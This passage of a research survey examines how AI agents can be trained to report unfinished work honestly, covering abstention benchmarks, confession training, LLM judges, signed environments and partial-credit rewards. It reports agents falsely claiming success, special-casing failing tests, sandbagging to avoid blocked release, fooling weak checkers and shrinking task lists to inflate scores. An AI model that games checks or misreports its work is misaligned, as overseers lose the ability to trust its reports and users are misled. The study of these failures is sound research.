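Across all models and tests, RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 percentage points on average, while GRPO with an outcome-only reward lowered it by 1.0. Two of the three sets of tests contained only tasks the models had not seen in training.

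The improvement came mainly from agents acting on what they already believed. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still contained several possible answers, untrained models that wrote such lists committed to an answer 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and test. After RLVB, they did so 0.1–2.2% of the time. They also took more steps than before, though the steps were no more informative.

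A simpler remedy was to have the harness reject each agent's first answer and prompt the agent to check whether it had enough evidence. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6–11 points on the kitchen tasks but changed it by less than 2 points on the other tests. Such a prompt may therefore do little if the agent has misread its evidence.

RLVB doesn't reward abstention, so its trained agents left more episodes unanswered, as the last row of the table shows. Most of the additional unanswered episodes came from MineSweeper, where the trained agents answered in only 3–16% of episodes. Of Qwen3-VL-4B's 81 unanswered MineSweeper episodes, 44 had produced no new evidence in their last ten turns. The agents had learned to wait for evidence but not to stop when none was coming. If developers train agents to wait for evidence without teaching them to report failure, more runs could end at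 the turn limit with nothing to show the user.

When the turns run out, a harness could pass on the agent's list of possible answers as part of such a report. "It is under cup 2 or cup 4", for example, is honest and useful. But after training, the list matched the evidence exactly on only 41–75% of turns in the puzzles and games. The method also requires a simulator with a complete set of possible answers, which a search of the open web doesn't have.

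### Knowing when not to act

An agent that changes files or moves money can do harm before it realises it should have stopped. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 existing models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. It passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always refuses scores zero.

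In 166 pairs, the agent could spot the problem from the request or the list of tools, for example because a detail was missing. In the other 97, it could discover the problem only while working, when a tool failed, two sources disagreed or a new risk appeared.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Better performance on ordinary tasks did not reliably bring better abstention. Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

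| What the agent did when it should have stopped | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The outcome in the last row is rare, but it combines the damage with a false report. In a less deceptive case, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Telling the user afterwards was honest, but the user no longer had a flight. An agent with few turns left should therefore avoid starting a change it may be unable to finish or undo.

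When agents failed to stop for a problem that appeared during the task, they had already seen it in a tool's output 74% of the time. GPT-5 abstained every time a critical tool failed but only 38% of the time when the evidence conflicted, counting only tasks whose normal version it could complete. This fits the idea that agents report a failure more readily when the harness shows it to them plainly. But the same model often hid a broken file reader in the tests by Guo and colleagues, so the pattern isn't dependable.

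The benchmark's eight kinds of problem do not include running out of turns. A turn limit announced by the harness would resemble a tool failure, but a search that gradually stops making progress would be harder to notice.

### Explaining the reason

A refusal without a reason is little help in deciding what to do next. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to explain their refusals. In their system at the e-commerce company Shopify, a coordinating model passes merchants' requests to specialised subagents. A subagent that can't handle a request returns one of four labels (ambiguous query, insufficient input, missing capability or misrouting) with a short explanation. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, try another subagent or suggest an alternative.

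One merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The system can't filter by age or gender, but the original subagent searched for customers tagged "male" and with that age range. The coordinator then told the merchant that it had found no such customers. The system could never have run the requested search, though the reply looked like an honest "not found". With EARS, the subagent reported that the filters were unavailable, and the coordinator offered to select customers by location or purchases instead.

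Xie and colleagues trained the subagents by imitation on 13,853 interactions, of which 1,086 were abstentions. Several judge models had to agree on a label before an abstention from live use entered the training data.

| Measure | Original subagents | Told about the four labels | Trained with EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Customer selection: correct meaning | 61.9% | 65.8% | 82.7% |
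| Business analytics: correct meaning | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from customer selection, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. In analytics, under 2% did, and training on abstentions did no harm. In a separate test on 2,000 real requests, human experts rated 84% of the full system's responses successful, up from 71.5%. When a subagent abstained, it was right 93% of the time, but it abstained in only 70% of the cases where it should have.

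This is the most practical evidence that a model can learn to explain a failure without refusing too much. But the subagents turn requests into database queries, and most of their reasons for abstaining are apparent at the start. An agent at its turn limit would need another label, such as "out of turns", and would have to describe what it had done. The coordinator must also relay the explanation accurately.

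### Would the training carry over to other budgets?

No published study appears to train agents to abstain when their budget runs out and then test them under different budgets. This matters because an agent could learn to abstain at a particular turn instead of recognising that its search has failed. An agent that learned to say "not found" on its eighth turn would run out of turns before saying it under a five-turn limit, and would give up too soon under a twenty-turn limit.

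*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four ways of training search agents and shows how a smaller budget can disrupt learned behaviour. Two of the methods produced agents that averaged about eight searches when allowed 32 turns, and their performance dropped noticeably when the test limit was below eight. The other two produced agents that averaged four searches and were much less sensitive to the limit.

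Sun and colleagues' search agents adapted to budgets larger than those in their training, and other experiments also suggest that agents can learn to adapt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) covers agents that use simulated apps under limits on steps, tokens or calls to the apps. Agents that were trained on six budgets adjusted to step and call limits outside the range of those budgets. When steps were scarce, they made more calls per step, whereas agents trained with ordinary GRPO made about one call per step whatever the limit.

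*AdaTurn* (2026) comes closest to training the final turn, but it trains the agent to answer rather than admit failure. It builds on the image-searching agents of Lai and colleagues, which often ran out of turns under tight limits. After practising forced answers at the limit, the agents did better on nearly all tests with four turns, and most of the improvement remained with 32 turns. Training on the whole attempt worked better than training only on the forced answer.

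The same design could test honest reporting. Developers could let the agent say "not found" on the final turn, vary the turn limit during training, and test the agent with shorter and longer limits. To detect lazy abstention, they could give the agent more turns on the questions it declined and see how many it answers correctly.

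## Can an honest report be rewarded separately from the result?

A reward for "I don't know" competes with the reward for a right answer, which makes its size hard to set. A developer can avoid this by scoring the work and the truthfulness of the agent's report separately. An agent that fails loses the points for the work whatever it writes, but it can still earn full marks for an honest report.

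Ordinary rewards often ignore what the agent reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two attempts at a task in which the agent had to deliver some audio clips and report accurately whether it had done so. Both times, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the call. In one attempt the agent apologised for the error, and in the other it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both attempts earned full reward because the grading program checked only the final state, not the trajectory.

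Suppose an honest report passes the check with probability v and a false one with probability q. If the report's score depends only on passing, honesty earns more on average when

v > q

The checker can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it accepts honest reports more often than false ones. But if a single grade gives nothing for admitting failure, a false claim can earn more reward on average, even if it rarely passes.

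Separate scores also let the model learn from groups of attempts that all fail, which GRPO could not otherwise use. Suppose the library agent makes eight attempts, none finds the year, and every answer earns 0. The model learns nothing from these attempts if only the outcome is rewarded. But if three of the reports admit the failure and five claim success, and the developer compares the reports separately, the honest ones get an advantage of +1.29 and the false ones −0.77. Runs that hit a turn limit mostly fail, so they could supply many such groups.

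### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method of this kind. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a report on how well that answer followed its instructions. In the confession, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

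A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers uncertainties. Nothing the model admits there affects the reward for its main answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating, breaking instructions and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

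Another experiment supports the idea that the checker can be weak. The model had to write texts with exact word counts, for example a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model, which was bad at counting, checked both the text and the confession. The model learned to fool this checker by writing the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true count. As training went on, the checker caught fewer of the faulty texts, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

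Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might cheat on the task but not on the confession. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more on average. The model could then try to fool the confession judge, also with a 50% chance of success, or it could admit the trick. The admission is easy to write and check, so it probably passes more than half the time. They compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model earns a reward for turning itself in and also keeps the reward for the original offence.

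An agent at its turn limit would often be in a similar position. It can write "I never opened the archive's file" in one sentence, and a judge can confirm it from the trajectory.

OpenAI says almost all of the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is more reassuring about deliberate lying than about unfinished work, because an agent that has lost track of which files it read cannot confess to skipping the others. Nor can a lead agent confess to skipped work if it believed its subagents' false reports.

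Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named a specific instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where the confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. An agent might similarly admit that a task is unfinished without mentioning that it stopped with turns to spare. The confession's rigid format adds to this risk, because a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that none of them covers.

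### The main answer can still be false

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad answers but do not prevent them. The main answer still earns its usual reward, so if that reward favours guessing, the library agent will still reply "The library opened in 1912". The agent may then confess that no source gave the year, but this helps the user only if the harness passes the confession on.

After training, a harness could reasonably show the confession beside the answer, or withhold any answer that the confession contradicts. During training, however, using confessions to lower the reward for the main answer would penalize admissions again and give the model an incentive to hide its failures in both the answer and the confession.

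Training the confession might also change the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that this training adjusts the same weights that produce the answer, which could in theory make the model less capable or force a trade-off between ability and honesty. It instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the adapter therefore can't damage the main answer or make it more honest.

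None of the kinds of test OpenAI lists concerns a turn limit. To use confessions with an agent that has a turn limit, a harness would have to reserve at least one model call for them.

### Is it enough to ask?

Some models already report honestly when a harness prompts them to, even without training for it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution can pass. In 55 runs, the agent passed anyway by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case.

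Each run ended as soon as the code passed. By then, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not disclosed the trick in any of their 52 cases, mostly because they had written no visible text. The harness then prompted the models for a final report covering what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports mentioned the special case.

This fits Greenblatt's experience that models admitted to unfinished work when he asked. But these agents had already passed the visible tests, so admitting a trick may have been easier than admitting to having nothing to deliver.

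Adding a structured record to the answer seems to work less well. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of agent work in which a query never returned its results. Each log ended with a question that only those results could answer. The model had to answer the question and, in the same response, fill in the record, which had a section for anything unresolved.

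In 71 of the 100 records, the model declared that nothing remained open. In a repeat of the experiment, 70 answers did not mention the missing results, and neither did the records attached to them. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it said yes for all 110 logs in the check.

Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" had a larger effect than the form. Only 9 answers then failed to mention the gap, down from 73, although most of the others were still based on the incomplete data, with a caveat added.

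A confession, by contrast, comes after the answer, and OpenAI trains it with its own reward. Rocchia's experiment can't show which of these differences matters, and it covers only one model and one situation. But it suggests that a harness shouldn't rely on a closing tool with a field for missing work. Asking a separate question after the work ends looks safer.

### Judges that prefer a confident failure

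To reward honest reports, developers must be able to tell which reports are honest, and they often leave this to a language-model judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund.

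The main data are 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with agents from eight model families. The agent failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and human labels matched the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

| Domain | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
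| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently. This may discourage false claims, but one domain is too little evidence to be sure. Across models, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

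A second set of data comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated personal apps and can record "success" or "fail" at the end. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status (75.8%), the agent claimed success. The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%), which counts against the idea that harder tasks lead to more false claims. But these agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Those runs probably included any that a limit had cut off.

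Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agents in a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs had completed their tasks, using several versions of the prompt. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. Most other combinations of judge and prompt scored between 0.46 and 0.58.

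When Advani compared the judges' ratings of false successes and honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. Both groups had failed, so a judge that rated only the outcome would rate them about equally and score around 0.5. These judges usually rated the honest failure as worse. Three of them rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" on a scale from 0 to 1. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, a failed agent would receive roughly 0.3 points more for claiming success than for admitting failure.

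Advani asked the judges whether the task was complete, not whether the agent's report was true. Asking about the report's honesty would be more suitable, but a judge would still have to detect that the refund does not exist.

On AppWorld, the judges' best AUROC was only 0.54, but this is weak evidence about how well they detect failure because every run in that comparison had failed.

A simple program that learned from word statistics scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But it would make a poor reward, because half of its flags were wrong and an agent in training could learn to avoid the phrases it detects. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest failures in confident language changed the verdicts of both programs and judges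 in 20–25% of cases.

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors could distinguish agents that tried to game a score from agents that failed honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for a small Llama model, but these estimates are rough because only 14 runs contained an attempt to game the score. Two fixed rules that checked the log for known tricks caught all 14 and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures.

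### Checking each claim against the record

A judge can do much better if it compares each claim with the trajectory instead of giving an overall impression. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *T1*) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support.

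They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. More than two thirds of these claims overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user did not get the change they wanted. A checker that used only the test results would have accepted this report.

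Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and look for evidence of each one in the trajectory. They tested it on 2,356 claims against the same model given the same files and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

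These results are far more encouraging than Advani's, although the tasks and measures differ. The detector still missed 13% of unfaithful claims, and an agent trained against it would have an incentive to make the kinds of claim it misses. Yang and colleagues warn about this and cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator that learned to insert assurances of success into its output. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate.

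A program can check some claims without a language model. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report with a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A judge that reads only for overall quality may miss the discrepancy, but a program that recalculates the figure will catch it. So far, *Reward Engine* only suggests using such checks in reinforcement learning.

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) does use a record in training an agent to write weather reports. The server that runs the agent's tools records whether they returned the required data. If they did not, the attempt receives a reward of −0.05, however good the report looks. This removes the benefit of inventing a forecast without consulting any data.

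However, the rule doesn't compare each claim with the data, so an agent that obtained some data can still misdescribe it. And if the tools fail, an honest message about the failure gets the same −0.05 as an invented forecast.

### Reports that are too cautious

An honesty score that only penalises false claims can also make agents too cautious, because the safest report is one that claims almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges too much. The score for the work should be the same for all three, but the score for reporting should differ.

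For the library agent, the test might look like this. The last column adds a point for each supported finding and subtracts one for each false claim.

| Report | Score for the work | Points for false claims only | Points for findings and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The archive's file gives 1912 as the year." | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "The library existed by 1931. I did not find the year it opened." | 0 | 0 | +1 |
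| "The history of the library is uncertain, and my searches may have missed something." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A vague report scores the same as a faithful one unless the reward counts reported findings. The same applies to unfinished programming work. One agent in the study reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but it was missing from one of them. A good correction would keep the six true claims and flag the seventh. Withdrawing the whole statement would hide real progress from the user.

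Yang and colleagues have not run this test. They also leave open whether feedback on individual claims would make agents more faithful without making them worse at their tasks.

### A task where the right report is "failed"

Developers can also build tasks in which an agent earns no reward unless it reports a failure. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, released one called prove-your-work. The agent writes a small program that sorts version numbers. Every correct solution passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the other, because that test relies on a data file that lists two versions in the wrong order.

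The agent may change only one file, which rules out editing the faulty test. It must also write a short report with a line that gives the last test command it ran and whether the tests passed. According to the instructions, the user is going into a meeting and will read only this report.

A program outside the agent's reach records and signs every command and its result, so the agent cannot alter the evidence. After the run, a verifier uses this record and the final files to decide three things, each worth 0 or 1. The reward is their product:

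reward = correct code × unchanged tests × true report

An agent therefore earns 0 if its code is correct but it reports "passed" despite the failing test, and 1 if it reports "failed". The reward is also 0 if the agent hedges by leaving out the required line or claiming both outcomes. Before release, Ghosh checked that two honest solutions earned 1 and that 22 scripted cheats, including both kinds of hedging, earned 0.

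The harness also gives the agent time to report. An agent has 24 turns and 20 minutes. If it runs out of either, the harness sends a message that time is up and the reviewer needs the report now, then gives it three more turns to write one. This separates the budget for the work from the budget for the report, although an agent could use the extra turns to keep working.

Claude Opus 5.5 earned the reward in all 16 of its runs. It took a median of 6.5 turns, far below the limit, so these runs provide little evidence about what agents write when they run out of turns. On an earlier version of the task, the small model Qwen3.5-4B earned 0 in all three runs, but Ghosh says its reports were honest.

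Those three runs show that the default reward does not reward honesty separately from success. Because it multiplies its parts, an agent with faulty code gets 0 whether its report is true or false. A successful agent still has to report honestly to earn the reward, but the agents most likely to run out of turns are the failing ones.

The verifier publishes the three parts separately, and Ghosh suggests that a developer could weight them to give some credit for an honest report on unfinished work. For example, if correct code earned 0.8 points and a true report earned 0.2, a failing agent would get 0.2 for admitting the failure and nothing for hiding it.

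The verifier also checks only the line about the tests, so the agent could lie elsewhere in its report. The agent can also pass without reporting a failure if it writes a correct solution with an exception for the one faulty pair of versions, then truthfully reports that the tests passed. The hidden tests don't catch the exception.

Ghosh released the task as an environment and did not train a model on it, so there is no evidence yet that such training makes agents more honest. A model trained on it might find other loopholes, or it might learn to report "failed" on every task of this kind. To rule out the second possibility, a developer would have to mix in tasks where every test can pass and the honest report is "passed".

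## How can unfinished work earn credit without paying for excuses or early quitting?

An agent that audits 12 of 20 files before its turns run out has done something useful, but an outcome-only reward gives it 0, the same as an agent that opened no files. Partial completion is common on long tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each item right, it completes all 20 only 12% of the time. At 80%, it completes them about 1% of the time.

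Graded credit rewards an agent for the part of the task it finished. Suppose a model attempts the audit eight times without completing it, finishing 12 files in four attempts and 4 files in the other four. Under an outcome-only reward, all eight attempts earn 0, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. If each finished file earns 0.03, the rewards are 0.36 and 0.12, so the better attempts get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. Graded credit also gives an honest agent something to lose by lying, unlike a reward that gives every unfinished attempt 0.

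### Does partial credit improve training?

Unfinished work can earn credit without rewarding excuses or early quitting, particularly on tasks that a model almost never completes. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on artificial word problems that require a chain of intermediate results. A judge model counted how many of these results each attempt reached. One version of the reward credited the whole attempt with the total. Another split the attempt into four parts and credited each part with the results it added.

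| Reward | Correct answers, 8-step problems | 16-step problems | 24-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit for each part | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Training on final answers already worked well on the 8-step problems but barely helped on the longer ones. Partial credit did help there, although on the longest problems only the version that credited each part made a difference. The models worked without tools, and the experiment measured whether their answers were correct, not whether their reports were honest.

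For agents, a harness can often detect progress directly. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses visible changes in simulated environments, such as an agent picking up an object or reaching the next page of a shop. But not every such step is real progress. *MileGPO* (2026), which infers milestones from successful attempts, found that milestones can add noise unless the method weights them by reliability. The best design may also depend on the model's size. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that smaller models benefit from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learn faster from simpler, frequent rewards.

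Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes has a mixed record. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewarding only programs that pass every test. With GRPO, the final success rates of three models were 40.9%, 44.2% and 22.8% with fractional rewards, and 40.6%, 46.4% and 22.9% with all-or-nothing rewards. Fractional rewards sped up early learning for the first model, but that advantage faded.

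A program can pass many tests and still be far from correct. In one example, a brute-force program passed 84% of its tests before running out of time, and scored higher than a program that used a better method but had a small mistake. The researchers examined 392 tasks on which every attempt had failed. In 318 of them, some attempts needed only a small repair and others took the wrong approach. The best wrong-approach program outscored the best repairable one in 36.5% of those 318.

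An audit is easier to score in parts, because 12 properly checked files remain useful whatever happens to the other eight. Fractional scores may also suit much longer tasks, such as those in *T1*, where pass-or-fail training failed.

### Credit for work that only looks like progress

Partial credit backfires when an agent can earn it without doing any of the work. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a small model learned to write programs in Lua. A program that passed every test earned 1, and one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model trained without partial credit solved 24.8% of the test problems, while two models trained with it solved 13.3% and 15.6%. During training, the models often said they were giving a "draft" answer and submitted a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0" every time.

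Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, gave partial credit for progress when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. A program that failed completely scored −10, and each stage it reached, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1. The harness detected these stages from messages the program printed as it ran. A separate copy of the model, left unchanged by the training, inserted the print statements to keep the agent from earning credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything.

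Across 12 competitions, the trained model's best attempts beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. That figure measures the whole method, including a change that stopped training from favouring fast programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

### A reward for a 20-item audit

Here is one way to score an audit of 20 items. The numbers are only illustrative.

reward = 0.03 × verified items + 0.4 if all 20 are verified − 0.1 × claimed items found to be false

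An item is verified if the agent reports it as done and a check confirms this. Suppose that the harness checks every claim.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes all 20 and reports them | 0.60 + 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Finishes 12 and reports 12 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Quits after 4 and reports 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Finishes 12 and claims 20 | 0.36 − 0.80 | −0.44 |

An agent that quits early loses 0.03 for each item it could still have finished, and it earns nothing for an elaborate explanation of why it stopped. If an item is impossible, for example because a file is corrupt, the developer could also reward the agent for reporting that, provided the harness can confirm the obstacle.

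GRPO would compare these rewards within a group. Suppose one attempt completes the audit, four honestly report 12 items and three falsely claim 20. The complete audit gets an advantage of about +1.75, the honest partial reports get +0.45 each and the false claims get −1.18 each. But if the other seven attempts all honestly report 12, they get −0.38 each, the same as under an outcome-only reward. Partial credit therefore doesn't replace a separate reward for an honest report.

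Checking every item may be too expensive. Suppose that the harness checks each claim with probability x, and that unchecked claims earn credit as if they were true. Leaving the completion bonus aside, a false claim earns on average

0.03(1 − x) − 0.1x

which is above zero when x is below 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%.

The completion bonus raises this figure. An agent with k unfinished items can claim all 20 and collect the extra 0.4 if every false claim escapes a check. Compared with an honest report, it gains on average

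k × [0.03(1 − x) − 0.1x] + 0.4(1 − x)^k

| Items actually finished | False claims needed for the bonus | Claiming all 20 pays if the harness checks fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 26% of items |
| 16 | 4 | 36% |
| 18 | 2 | 55% |
| 19 | 1 | 81% |

The agent has the most to gain from a false claim when it has almost finished, because a single one can then be worth 0.43. A simple remedy is for the harness to check all 20 items before awarding the bonus. If the agent reports that its work is incomplete, the harness could still check only a sample, as long as the sample covers well over 23% of the items.

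A larger penalty would also reduce the number of checks needed, but it would discourage honest claims. If every claim is checked and the penalty is 0.1, reporting an item raises the agent's expected reward only if the agent is more than 77% sure it did the item correctly. With a penalty of 0.3, that threshold rises to 91%, so agents might leave out work that is probably right.

### Settling for the easy parts

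If all 20 items earn the same reward, an agent short of turns gets the most reward by doing the quickest ones. The user may be happy with that, unless the hard files are the most likely to contain serious defects. The developer can weight items by importance, but rewards for progress can also distort an agent's behaviour in less obvious ways.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes an early example from researchers who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward again on each lap. An auditing agent could similarly earn repeated credit by reopening and closing the same item.

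Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the agent loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving towards it, so a full circle earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward preserves the best policies, and that any other kind of added reward can change them unless more is known about the task.

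The end of an episode needs special care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode of N steps:

total with shaping = original total + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The last term is the same for every attempt from a given start, so it can't affect which policy is best, but the potential of the final state can because it depends on what the agent did. In one of Grześ's examples, an agent can end in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the agent earns 1,000 for the worse ending and 110 for the better one. Setting the potential to zero wherever the episode stops, including at a step limit, fixes this.

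For the audit, however, this would remove the partial credit. Suppose the potential is 0.03 times the number of verified items and the agent runs out of turns after verifying 12. It has collected 0.36 along the way, and setting the potential to zero at the end takes all of it back. This kind of shaping can still help a training method that credits individual steps. But it would have no effect on ordinary GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total reward, because shaping leaves that total unchanged when γ = 1.

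A developer who wants agents to hand over partial work therefore has to give some credit for it, and this can change the best policy. Suppose an agent has 20 items to audit. It can either work through 12 of them one by one or write a script that has a 30% chance of completing all 20 and otherwise completes none. If only a full audit counts, the script is better, with an average reward of 0.30 against 0. Under the graded reward, completing 12 items earns 0.36, so working through them is better. That is the right choice if 12 audited items are worth 0.36 of a full audit to the user. If the user can't release the software without a full audit, the credit for 12 items is too high.

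Fu and colleagues deliberately let unsuccessful attempts keep their partial credit. They prove that this preserves the best policies if some policy is certain to reach the goal, because a complete solution earns full credit even for intermediate results it skipped. Under a tight turn budget, there may be no such policy. The highest-scoring policy may then be to collect as much partial credit as possible, even if another policy is more likely to finish.

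Partial credit doesn't always prevent early guessing, either. In another of their experiments, on very hard math problems, a model trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens learned to guess early and stop. When they later allowed 16,000 tokens, it did worse than a model trained with 4,000. The researchers suggest that the 8,000-token limit made finishing just possible, so the model rushed to answer. The model trained with 4,000 tokens never solved a problem within that limit, so it could earn credit only for intermediate results.

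### Shrinking the job

An agent can also raise its completion rate by reducing the amount of work that counts. Kezendirane built a task in which an agent reconciles customer orders with delivery records. The visible score is the share of orders in the submitted list that the agent has marked complete. The agent can remove orders from the list, and it can mark an order complete without doing the work.

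Three scripted runs with six orders each show why the score is not enough.

| What happened | Visible score | Orders done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted all six, made mistakes in three, and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% |
| Did three, and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% |
| Did three, and removed the other three from the list | 100% | 50% |

Kezendirane undid the suspicious actions and recalculated the score to tell these runs apart. Restoring the removed orders, or clearing the completion marks that had no evidence, lowered the score to 50% in the last two runs. The first run had no such actions to undo, so its score stayed at 100%.

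The third run would also pass a check of its report against its trajectory, because every order left on the list is complete. An honesty reward that penalizes only false statements would therefore miss the problem. A small Llama model inflated its score in one of these two ways in 12 of 60 runs. Kezendirane cannot tell how often this was deliberate, since a confused agent might take the same actions.

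Agents can instead add easy work. In nine of 288 submitted runs in a later experiment, an even smaller model tried to raise its score by adding orders that were not part of the task. Kezendirane then tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a monitor on 25 scripted runs of this kind. The monitor usually described the extra orders correctly but never flagged them as manipulation.

In the audit, the harness should therefore keep the list of 20 items and always count out of 20, so that the agent gains nothing by dropping or adding items. If the user has only asked for a review of "the code", the harness can set the list from the files before the agent starts.

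The later experiment also found the opposite error in 160 of 162 honest failures, where the visible score was below the agent's real progress because the agent had done work correctly without marking it complete. Rewarding only items that the agent reports as done, as the audit reward does, would give the agent a reason to report this work.

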